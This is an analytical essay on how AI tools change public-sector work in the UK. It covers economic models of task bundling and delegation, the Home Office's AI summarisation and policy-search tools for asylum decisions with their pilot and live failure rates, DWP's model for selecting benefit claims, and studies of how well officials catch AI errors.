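Garicano compares bookkeeping clerks with accountants. Recording transactions is easy to separate from the rest of a company's finances, whereas an accountant applies tax law to a particular client, signs an audit that banks rely on and carries the legal risk. US government projections show employment of bookkeeping and auditing clerks falling by 6% over the decade to 2034, while employment of accountants and auditors grows by 5%.

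The comparison fits the theory, but projections are weak evidence, and it is easy to call a bundle strong after the job has survived. A useful test would be to measure the three traits first and then track which jobs change. According to *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk on the book *Messy Jobs*, good research on which bundles will survive is still lacking. The talk also describes unbundling as the real threat to workers, since a fall in coordination costs could leave little of the original job.

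Even a strong bundle may protect only some of the people who work on a case. Gans finds that bundling can preserve the most expert job while eliminating the job of less expert staff who used to do the automated task. For example, a department might keep every case manager but no longer need the junior staff who prepared their files.

### When the quality of tasks multiplies

Michael Kremer's 1993 paper *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* is named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. An O-ring model multiplies the quality of every task to get the quality of the final product, so one badly done task can ruin the whole. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates this with a cook who follows most, but not all, of the steps in a recipe.

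*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker with a fixed amount of time, who can spend longer on the remaining tasks and do them better when a machine takes one over. Suppose an official handles a case by reading the evidence, questioning the claimant and writing the decision, and scores 0.9 out of 1 for quality on each task. Multiplying the scores gives the quality of the whole case, about 0.73. If AI reads the evidence equally well and the extra time raises the official's other two scores to 0.95, the quality of the case rises to about 0.81. But if not reading the evidence lowers those two scores to 0.85, it falls to about 0.65.

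Gans and Goldfarb's model includes the first effect, which they call "focus". The second comes from the spillovers in a strong bundle. Whether officials do their other tasks better or worse depends on which effect is larger, and that probably differs between offices. Marking the summaries alone would miss both effects, but a department could compare decisions in cases where officials read the full file with decisions in similar cases where they read an AI summary.

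The model also implies that a department assessing tasks one at a time could miss gains, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating the others. Two tools may be worth adopting together even if neither is worthwhile alone. Average exposure is also a poor guide to job losses, because the tasks AI cannot do may become bottlenecks and grow more valuable once the other tasks are automated. Ledingham and colleagues calculate this kind of average for each Civil Service role.

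The O-ring model multiplies the quality of each step, which is a strict assumption for government work because a later check can sometimes correct a bad step. For example, a tribunal can replace a PIP decision that rested on a poor assessment. The model fits better where claimants do not challenge the decision, or where the harm is already done by the time they win.

### Chains of AI steps with one check at the end

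Checking every AI output takes time, so an office may let AI do several steps in a row and check only the last. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call this an AI chain. An analyst might ask AI to find some data, analyse it and draft a report, and then read only the report. If the report is wrong, the analyst tries again until it is right. The expected human time is:

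time for one check of the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is the probability that AI gets that step right. A longer chain fails more often but still needs only one check per attempt. Demirer and colleagues illustrate the effect with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | Chance AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
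| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 |

Taken separately, the first two steps are faster by hand and only the third is faster with AI. Dividing the work this way takes 25 + 6 + (4 ÷ 0.9), or 35.4 units of time. Giving AI all three steps takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6 units. AI therefore does the second step, even though it usually fails at it, because stopping for a person to do it would take longer than repeating the whole chain.

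The saving depends on the person checking always recognising a failure, an assumption that matters a great deal in public administration. The chain in the example succeeds on only about 26% of attempts. If the checker missed half of the failures, as in the summary example, about 59% of the outputs they accepted would be wrong. The recorded time would fall from 15.6 units to 6.4 because the checker would send back fewer attempts, so a manager who looked only at time would conclude that the process had improved.

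The time AI saves also depends on the order of the steps. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, two of four steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. If the suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both with one check, and the process takes about 24 units of time. If they alternate with the unsuitable ones, it is fastest to use no AI, and the process takes 28. Two roles with the same mean exposure and the same dispersion could therefore offer quite different time savings, because neither measure reflects the order of the work.

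Demirer and colleagues find signs of this pattern in data on American occupations and business processes. Steps that people already give to AI tend to be consecutive, and a similar step is more likely to go to AI in a process where the neighbouring steps do too. A language model had to work out the order of tasks in the occupations, but the results also hold for processes whose order practitioners had documented. These findings are correlations, and they do not show that the grouped work is as good.

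### What happens when managers measure speed

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why measuring one task can harm another in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. When the tasks compete for the employee's attention, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer may do best to pay a fixed salary. They give the example of teachers, who may neglect teaching creative thinking if their pay depends on pupils' test scores.

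Departments can count the minutes spent on each case more easily than the errors officials miss. Suppose a target for faster casework leads officials to halve the time they spend checking each AI summary. The cost of checking falls from £10 to £5, but officials miss 80% of the errors instead of 50%. If each missed error loses £4,000, the department records a saving of £5 per summary while the full cost, including those losses, rises from £111 to £166. This can happen without any official being lazy, because careful checking shows up in the figures only as slower work.

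Official announcements often mention speed first. In 2025 the government promoted an AI helper for call-centre staff, developed with the charity Citizens Advice. It reported that the tool could halve the time needed to answer complex questions, but gave no figure for how many answers were right.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest, as one remedy, putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that a manager can set targets for the first without distorting the second. This works well if the tasks form a weak bundle, but splitting a strong bundle loses the spillovers between tasks. *Policy Unbundling and Special Interest Politics* (Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) also finds, in a model of political accountability, that combining policy areas in one office may lead to higher total effort when the areas are similarly complex. It would be safer to leave the checking with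 the official who decides and drop the speed target, or to plant known errors in a sample of summaries and measure how many of the errors officials find.

### Formal authority and real authority

An official can keep the right to decide and still lose much of their influence over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A manager who knows little about the options will often approve a subordinate's proposal if their interests are close enough. The manager could reject it but has no good reason to.

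In a simple version of the model, the manager is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed manager chooses for themselves. If only the subordinate is informed, the manager accepts the proposal, so the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose a case manager who reads the files can form an independent view in 80% of cases, and whoever prepares the summary has a usable proposal in 90%. The preparer then effectively decides 18% of cases. If the case manager reads only summaries and can form an independent view in 20% of cases, that share rises to 72%, although the rules and the signature on the letter have not changed.

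Part of the theory does not apply to AI. Aghion and Tirole studied how delegation motivates subordinates to gather information, but a summarising tool has no office or career and does not work harder when its summaries carry more weight. Some of the real authority may pass to people outside the case, such as the team that wrote the tool's instructions or the supplier that changed the model. Other people may hold some of this authority without knowing it.

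PIP had a version of this problem before AI, because case managers rely on the contractor's assessment report. But the assessor has met or spoken to the claimant and can explain why they chose a descriptor. Heavy workloads make the problem worse with or without AI. Aghion and Tirole show that overloaded managers leave more real authority to their subordinates. A department that uses AI to give each official more cases may therefore weaken the official's control in two ways, because the official reads less and has less time for each case.

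### The UK principle of March 2025

In March 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, set a rule for the Civil Service that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that digital tools or AI can do "better, quicker and to the same high quality and standard" (UK government, *I will reshape the state to deliver security for working people*, 2025). The announcement gives a figure of up to £45 billion for the savings and productivity benefits of digitising public services. Starmer presented AI as a further opportunity, separate from that figure.

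The rule is more careful than some of the reaction to it suggested, because it has a quality condition and the word "substantive" leaves room for a short check. It also fits much government work. Heart's *'Almost certain' civil service staff numbers will be cut* reported on the same plans, whose targets included the 45,000 envelopes that staff at the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) open each day. Even the FDA, a union for senior civil servants, accepts in *Structure over speed* that data entry, form processing and scheduling are highly susceptible to automation, though it raises concerns about jobs and accountability. Sorting letters teaches officials little that they need for other tasks, and a wrongly sorted letter is usually easy to redirect.

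In Civil Service World's *PM acknowledges 'risks' with increased use of AI in government*, Starmer also applied the argument to professional work, naming planning and probation as services where AI could collect the information and leave officials more time for judgement. This is the best case for the principle, because an official's time may be worth far more than their salary when people are waiting for help. Suppose an hour of the official's time is worth twice as much as in the first example. Doing the summary by hand then costs £68, while delegating it costs £51, including the £20 for lost knowledge, so delegating is again cheaper.

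The strong-bundle objection is that the rule is applied to each task separately. An AI summary of a probation file could be as accurate as the officer's own and still leave the officer knowing less about the person they supervise. Gathering the information is part of how the officer forms a judgement, so separating the two is riskier than Starmer's description suggests.

Monge (2026), in *Government is a messy job*, points to another gap, between Starmer's claim about tasks and Peter Kyle's claim about jobs. Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, said the same week that the number of civil servants would go down. That follows from Starmer's claim only if departments can combine the tasks left over from several posts into fewer posts, which is easier with weak bundles.

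Monge charts how hard several public roles are to unbundle and describes the placements as exploratory judgement. Monge argues that AI could technically do the work of benefits processors, but the law still requires an official to answer for each decision. A large share of teachers' work is exposed to AI, but their tasks depend on relationships within and across classrooms. The table adds Garicano's three traits to this sorting, and nobody has yet tested it against how these roles change.

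| Public work | Strength of the bundle | Which argument fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting post, entering data, scheduling | Weak: predictable and easy to check | The 2025 principle |
| Processing benefit claims under fixed rules | Mostly weak, with occasional difficult cases | The principle for routine steps, with an official who answers for the decision |
| Deciding disputed PIP claims | Mixed: filing separates easily; reading, weighing and explaining do not | The principle for filing, the strong-bundle argument for the rest |
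| Probation and teaching | Strong: knowledge of the person affects every task | AI as an aid to the same professional |
| Advising ministers | Strong: success is hard to observe or attribute | AI as an aid to the same adviser |

### The ministerial brief

A ministerial brief is a short paper that prepares a minister for a decision or a meeting. In Monge's example, AI writes 80% of the words. The policy adviser then adds most of the value by cutting one paragraph and inserting a sentence of political framing. To make those changes, the adviser needs a sense of how much the minister already understands, who elsewhere in government will resist and whether now is a good time to raise the matter.

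The draft looks easy to delegate on the simple test, but a bad brief could cost far more than delegation saves. Delegating might save an adviser half a day, and the factual parts are quick to verify. But if the brief informs a decision worth £1 million, an increase of only half a percentage point in the rate of undetected errors costs £5,000 on average, far more than half a day of an adviser's time. The main error may also be an omission, such as a missing objection from the Treasury, which the adviser cannot find by checking the sentences in the draft.

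Nobody can apply the test properly to this task because, as Monge points out, the value of the brief lies in the quality of the decision, which people can rarely observe, let alone trace to a paragraph. Measuring that value by words or hours would credit most of it to AI and make the adviser look expensive. A department that cut the adviser's post on that basis would lose the contacts and knowledge that made the draft usable.

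None of this justifies banning AI from drafting. Monge's adviser uses AI throughout and still produces a good brief, as the theory predicts for a strong bundle. But advisers have to acquire their knowledge somehow, and LSE's *Banking AI gains without hollowing workforce capabilities* observes that first drafts, which AI handles easily, are among the tasks through which professionals have traditionally built their expertise. An adviser who has written a hundred briefs can probably tell which paragraph to cut from an AI draft, but a new recruit who has only edited such drafts may not notice that anything needs cutting.

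## How AI summaries, searches and case selection shape official decisions

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses AI to do some of the reading for asylum decisions, which are among the most serious it makes. One tool summarises asylum interviews, and another searches and summarises information about the countries people have fled. Both tools prepare material for officials, who still decide every claim, so the tools can affect the result only through what those officials read, ask and write.

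### An asylum claim from interview to decision

Someone who claims asylum in the UK first gives biometric data and documents at a screening interview. At a longer, substantive interview, they explain why they fear going home. The Home Office usually records this interview and produces a transcript, which can exceed 50 pages. An official, not necessarily the interviewer, then decides the claim and writes a decision letter. A rejected applicant can usually appeal to a tribunal. The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson describe these stages in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group. The group campaigns on digital rights and wants the government to stop using AI in immigration decisions.

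The official has to answer two questions. One is whether the applicant probably has a characteristic that could lead to persecution, such as a religion or political opinion, and fears persecution because of it. The other is whether there is a reasonable likelihood that they would face persecution if they returned. The interview matters most for the first question. For the second, the official also needs evidence about the country, which the Home Office publishes in Country Policy and Information Notes.

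The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) turns the interview transcript into a short summary for the decision-maker. The Asylum Policy Search tool (APS) is a chatbot that finds and summarises the country notes. Officials use APS both before the interview and when they write the decision, so it can influence the questions they ask the applicant and the reasons they give in the decision letter.

Both tools write new text. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, they run on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, so current models might make fewer errors. All asylum decision-makers have had APS since July 2025 and ACS since April 2026.

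Reviewers also check the quality of a sample of interviews and decisions. The Home Office's target is for at least 75% to get one of the top two scores. John Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that the department's main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for more than two years.

### What the pilots measured

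The Home Office tested both tools in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Decision-makers using the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers in the comparison group | 15 in each phase | 30 |
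| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Detected change in decision quality | None | None |

Each pilot ran in two decision-making units, which the Home Office chose because they were available. Staff logged their own cases, and the evaluation does not mention random assignment. Some of the time saving could therefore reflect faster staff or simpler cases. This is less of a concern for APS because its two groups had similar mixes of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum. The Home Office acknowledges that the units may not be typical and that a larger sample is needed to judge value for money.

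The pilots took place in different units, so they did not measure what happens when the same official uses both tools. Adding the two savings together and promising an hour per case would therefore be a mistake.

To assess quality, reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar proportion. The Home Office did not publish the sample size, so it is hard to know how large a fall in quality the check could have missed. If reviewers had checked 50 decisions from each group and upheld about 75%, for instance, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily have arisen by chance. Allen, Masters and Jackson also argue that the Home Office should have measured how well the tools identified the facts that matter to a claim.

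The bigger limitation is that specialists reviewed every ACS summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed the 9% that they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The quality result therefore applies only to screened summaries, and a department that dropped the screening could not assume the same quality. The 23-minute saving also does not count the specialists' time, because it compares only how long decision-makers spent reviewing transcripts. A department that kept the screening would have to subtract that time from the saving.

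Among people who used the summaries that passed screening, 23% were not fully confident in them. This figure appears to come from a survey that only 26 people answered, so it would represent six people.

The Information Commissioner ruled in June that the Home Office could withhold further information about how it evaluated the pilots (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

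### What happened to the screening

The Home Office does not appear to have kept screening every summary after ACS went live on 27 April 2026. That month an MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, did not mention screening in his reply, which Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) reproduces from the parliamentary record. He said that decision-makers must read all the evidence, that reviewers regularly check interviews and decisions, and that the department was still setting out its arrangements for evaluation and feedback.

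Specialists checked 203 summaries afterwards, between April and July 2026, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a report by the immigration law network EIN. Of these, 22% failed. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, or about 15% of the original 203.

Open Rights Group estimates that the 203 summaries represent about 0.3% of the 70,000 cases processed in those months. The true share may be higher, because 70,000 seems high for four months, given that only about 62,000 cases were awaiting an initial decision in September 2025. Even if ACS produced only 7,000 summaries, the specialists would have checked about 3% of them.

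The 22% is not directly comparable with the 9% from the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the marking rules, which the Home Office disclosed under a freedom of information request. A summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail on relevance alone. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The live failure rate is higher even though the live test seems more lenient on omissions. However, if specialists deliberately picked doubtful summaries to check, the rate for all summaries would be lower than 22%.

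Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Given how many summaries failed the specialists' checks, caseworkers probably miss many of the problems or do not report them. APS gets even less scrutiny. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped.

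The department's general quality statistics cannot fill the gap for now. In a February 2026 answer recorded by Parallel Parliament, Norris said the Home Office had delayed publishing its 2024/25 figures on decision quality while it reviewed the method.

### Where the saved time comes from

The Home Office says in its evaluation that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". Norris described a broader role in another answer in Parallel Parliament, saying that AI would provide information that "further informs outcomes". Both statements can be true if the process means only the final choice between granting and refusing asylum. If it also includes studying the evidence, ACS does part of that work, and the time saving depends on that.

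A saving of 23 minutes, or 32%, implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 minutes with one. Since decision-makers must still read the whole transcript, there are three plausible explanations for the difference:

- Faster reorientation. An official may return to a case after a gap or take over from the interviewer. Users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher that reminded them what the claim was about.
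- Less rereading. An official who has read the transcript once may use the summary to recall a detail while writing the letter. But the summaries in the pilot did not show where each fact appeared in the transcript, and some users said this limited the time they saved.
- Less reading. An official may skim the transcript, or skip parts of it, because the summary seems to cover them.

The first two are compatible with the rule that officials must read everything, and the third is not. A summary can replace a second reading without replacing the first, so Illingworth goes too far in arguing that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. But 49 minutes is enough to read many transcripts once, so the average cannot rule out skimming either.

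None of the 11 users interviewed after the pilot thought the summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence, because people often cannot tell what has influenced them. Researchers therefore use experiments to study automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other information contradicts it. Recording how long officials keep the transcript open and which pages they view, with and without a summary, would be more informative. Allen, Masters and Jackson recommend an audit trail that would show whether officials had considered the original material.

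Pressure to work quickly makes skimming more likely. Tuckett found that managers had set productivity targets with little or no equivalent emphasis on quality, and that it was hard to establish who was responsible for it. He gathered this evidence before ACS went live, so it describes conditions in the office before the tool arrived and doesn't show the tool's effects.

The minutes saved have not clearly led to faster decisions. EIN reports that Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Staffing or the mix of claims may also have changed, so these figures do not show that AI slowed the work, but they do mean that time saved on one task is poor evidence of a faster service.

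### How a preparatory task steers the decision

In an invented example, an applicant says early in her interview that she belonged to a banned political party. Halfway through, she mentions that police questioned her brother about her a month after she left the country. The AI summary includes her party membership but omits the police questioning.

The missing detail is the best evidence that the authorities are still looking for her. An official who relies on the summary may believe that she was a party member and still conclude that she would be safe if she returned. The omission can also affect the next task, because the official might ask APS about the risk to ordinary party members instead of the risk to members the police are already seeking. Even an accurate answer could then lead to the wrong decision.

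The decision letter might then contain no false statement, so a reviewer who read only the letter would have no reason to suspect a problem. The reviewer would have to check the transcript to find the missing fact. Applicants can get the transcript and recording of the interview but do not see the summary, where they would probably notice the omission at once.

Allen, Masters and Jackson list several reasons a language model might leave out or distort something important. It may give too little weight to the middle of a long text, rate relevance differently from a person, or miss something the speaker only implied. It may also be less accurate about cultures that rarely appear in its mostly English training data. The research they cite dates mainly from 2022 to 2024, so it applies better to models like GPT-4o than to the latest ones.

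An official who reads the full transcript might find the omission, but if they read the summary first, they may already have a view of what the case is about. Reading the transcript first and using the summary later as a reminder would be safer, but it would save less time if much of the summary's benefit comes from getting to know the case quickly.

APS has somewhat different weaknesses. The country notes are themselves summaries, as Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* points out, so APS produces summaries of summaries. Users in the pilot reported that APS gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries, which suggests that it does show its sources, although the barristers assume that, like ACS, it does not. References make an answer easier to check, but they do not help if the official asked the wrong question.

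The barristers suggest a tool that labels or indexes the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs where an applicant describes torture. It could still miss a paragraph, but it would direct the official to the applicant's own words instead of a paraphrase.

There is a reasonable case for using AI here. A tired official can also miss a remark on page 27, and the barristers accept that reducing the mental load could improve decisions. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a legal scholarship site, notes that research has repeatedly found bias and arbitrariness in human asylum decisions, which AI could in principle reduce. The Home Office could test whether ACS does so by comparing how often officials miss important facts with and without it. Comparing the share of decisions reviewers uphold is a much less direct test.

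### The legal opinion and the Home Office's response

Allen, Masters and Jackson signed their opinion in February 2026, and Open Rights Group published it in March. They accept that officials do not appear to be delegating the decision itself to the AI tools. The issue therefore differs from the one in the EU's SCHUFA case, in which judges held that a credit score can count as a decision if a lender relies on it heavily enough. The barristers mainly ask whether an official who relies on the tools can still decide a claim lawfully.

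They argue that officials must personally consider all the relevant evidence, even if an AI tool has processed it. If a summary leaves out the questioning of the applicant's brother and the official never reads that part of the transcript, the official has failed to consider relevant evidence. If the summary gets an important fact wrong, the decision may rest on an error of fact. Neither problem arises if the official properly considers all the original material, so this part of the argument depends heavily on whether officials save time by not doing so.

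The barristers believe that fairness entitles asylum applicants to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claim, to know how, and to see the summary. Applicants are well placed to correct a summary of their own words, and a mistake could send them back to persecution. The barristers conclude that failing to inform applicants is likely to be unlawful. A court might disagree, because a campaign group commissioned the barristers and they had only limited public information.

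The Home Office justifies not telling applicants on the grounds that ACS is an additional aid and decision-makers still have to review the full transcript. *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a similar response the department gave WIRED in October 2026. A spokesperson said that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation". The department also said that it monitors the tools regularly and had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

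The response addresses who makes the decision, which the barristers do not dispute. It does not explain how the department knows that officials read the full transcript, or why applicants should not see a summary they could correct.

There appears to be no reported judgment on the tools as of early December 2026, and no independent body had inspected them when Open Rights Group published its findings in October. The borders inspectorate has asked the group for more information while choosing its topics for next year, but has not confirmed an inspection. The inspectorate had already found the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools to be "varied".

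### Choosing which claims an official examines

AI can also influence decisions by choosing which cases officials examine. For example, the model that DWP is testing on Universal Credit selects claims for Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether a claim is correct. IBTimes UK reported in November 2026 the department's assurance that staff will make all the decisions, but this covers only decisions made after the model has chosen whose claims to review.

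An asylum official who distrusts an AI summary can check it against the transcript, but when a model selects which benefit claims to review, an official cannot learn about the unselected claims from the file under review. Even if each review is accurate, the reviews as a whole could fall unfairly on one group.

Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claims, and 5% of each group's claims contain an error. The model selects far more claims from Group A, but within each group it does no better than picking at random. Officials then review every selected claim perfectly.

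| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims containing an error | 500 | 500 |
| Claims selected for review | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors officials find | 50 | 10 |
| Correct claims reviewed | 950 | 190 |

Five times as many people in Group A have correct claims reviewed. Officials also find five times as many errors in that group, which could make the model's choices look justified. If the department then retrained the model on these results without accounting for how the model had selected the claims, the imbalance could continue or grow.

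A better model would find more errors per review than random selection, and fewer people with correct claims would have to prove that they are correct. To test whether a model does this, DWP could review a random sample of claims alongside those the model selects, then compare the error rates for different groups.

UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that in October 2026 an MP, Ben Spencer, asked DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals officials upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristics, such as sex, race or disability. DWP replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. The November report does not necessarily contradict this answer, because a review of whether a claim is correct is not a fraud investigation. But the word "directly" means the answer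 does not rule out a model selecting a claim for review and an official then referring it to investigators.

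## How well officials catch AI errors

DWP and the Home Office say that people make the decisions. This safeguard depends on officials noticing when the AI is wrong. Researchers have studied how well public-service workers catch such errors on child-protection hotlines, in job centres and, more recently, when using chatbot advice on benefit rules. The results differ widely. Hotline workers in one American county overruled many faulty risk scores, while clerks in Polish job centres accepted about 99% of the profiles their computer produced.

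### The four steps of a correction

To correct an error, a reviewer has to notice that something may be wrong, find evidence against the AI's output, judge that the evidence is stronger than the output, and override the output. A reviewer who succeeds at each step 80% of the time will correct only about 41% of errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Whether officials notice AI errors depends largely on their attention. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automated systems in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), their review found that people are especially likely to skip an independent check when they are under mental load. The same paper adds that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible. A wrong summary usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so officials get little warning from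 the writing itself.

Some errors also produce no alert for the official to check. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish errors of commission, where a person acts on a mistaken recommendation, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. An official who investigates a family because of a wrongly high score makes an error of commission. An official who closes a report of abuse because of a wrongly low score makes an error of omission, and nobody may look at that family again until another report arrives.

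An official who suspects an AI error needs evidence to check the output against and a reason to make the effort. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer AI errors when doing so took extra work.

Officials need knowledge of the subject to judge the evidence, and prejudice can distort their judgment. Two experiments tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert, so the experiments found no automation bias. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction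 came from an algorithm or an expert. A reviewer with this bias would catch some errors but let through those that harm a particular group.

Overriding an AI system can be personally risky for officials, because those who turn out to be wrong have to explain why they overrode it, while those who followed it can cite its output.

Automation bias covers failures at the first three steps, but not cases where an official knows the output is wrong and accepts it anyway. Training people to be more sceptical will do little to help an official who is already sceptical but afraid of their manager.

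### Polish clerks who rarely said no

Poland's job centres had this problem with overriding. Between 2014 and 2019, they used an automated system to sort unemployed people and decide what help each could get, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the system used 24 pieces of data, eight from registration and the rest from an interview that a clerk conducted at a computer. The clerk had to match each answer to a fixed list, such as the 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. The resulting score put the person in one of three profiles. About 30% of people were placed in the third, for those with the most serious difficulties, and in practice job centres offered them little.

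The government originally intended the system to be advisory, and the clerk could accept or reject the computer's profile. Early statistics indicate that clerks rejected just under 1 in 100. AlgorithmWatch says this was because staff mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

A system that is right 99% of the time should have a low override rate, so a low rate does not by itself show that reviewers are missing errors. Nobody seems to have measured what share of people the Polish system placed in the wrong profile. If the share was 10%, clerks corrected at most a tenth of the mistakes.

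Staff seem to have had doubts about the computer's decisions. In the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. It used interviews, documents and statistics to trace this reluctance to policy and to how the offices were run.

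They also found that some clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it. A clerk choosing among 22 options could presumably pick the answer that led to a better profile. Such workarounds may have helped the person at the desk, and the override rate understates clerks' resistance because it leaves them out. But the clerk and the computer then appear to agree in the file, so a supervisor or court would find no record of the disagreement, and the system's designers would not learn that anything was wrong.

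### Hotline workers with faulty scores

The best-known evidence that people can resist bad advice comes from Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline, where workers decide after each call whether to send an investigator. In August 2016, the county introduced a model that scores families from 1 to 20 for risk. Families who scored 18 or more for the risk that a child would be taken into care got a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

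A technical fault, discovered later, had been feeding the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of actual records. Most displayed scores were still correct or close to it, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers did. Their data, which also cover the period before the tool was introduced, contain 11,802 referrals in which the worker had a real choice.

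Workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it arrived, but after it arrived they chose more of the high-risk families and fewer of the others. They did not follow it blindly:

- When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 and should have been higher, workers investigated almost 60% of families. They investigated about 30% of the other families with the same displayed scores.
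- After investigation, more than half of the underestimated families in that range were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others.
- Workers investigated 66% of all families with a mandatory label, and 57% of those who had the label by mistake.

The last result is less impressive than the other two. Workers rejected 43% of the mistaken labels but 34% of all labels, so a mistake made rejection only somewhat more likely. They were much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. This may be reasonable on a child-abuse hotline, where missing a child in danger is worse than an unnecessary visit, but it would be worrying in fraud detection, where a score that is too high puts an innocent claimant under investigation.

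The study compares workers' decisions with a corrected score, which is also a prediction. Workers also had information the model never used, including the call itself, so some apparent overrides of a faulty score may have been unrelated to the error. The study does show that workers' decisions followed the facts of the case more closely than they followed the displayed score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest three likely reasons. Workers could still look at the original records, they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the tool gave only a score, with no summary that might have discouraged them from looking further. They also say workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. Workers apparently compensated for the fault in individual cases for months without realising the system had one.

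### A trial that measured harm to children

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The researchers randomly selected households for which the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be taken into care. The team saw no score for the rest.

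Teams were free to ignore the score but consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Children in households with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a modest effect that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Teams investigated more of the children at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall.

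The trial measured whether people using the tool made decisions that led to less harm, which is more useful to a department than how many of the tool's errors workers caught, which it did not count. Workers had an obvious way to improve on the score, because the model used a family's history but not the new allegation. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would probably get a low score, though state law would still require an investigation. The teams' notes suggest that the score also saved them from searching old records and let them concentrate on what had changed in the family.

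Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the algorithm would do better than the algorithm alone. The evidence for this is weaker than for their main result. Legal and practical constraints meant that the algorithm alone couldn't decide any families' cases, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened. The findings on race also need caution because Black children made up only about 4% of the sample.

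### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Those studies concern risk scores that workers saw before 2023. There is much less evidence on how well officials check the output of generative tools. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA* (behavioural public administration) names automation bias and selective adherence as risks for civil servants who use AI, and calls for more research.

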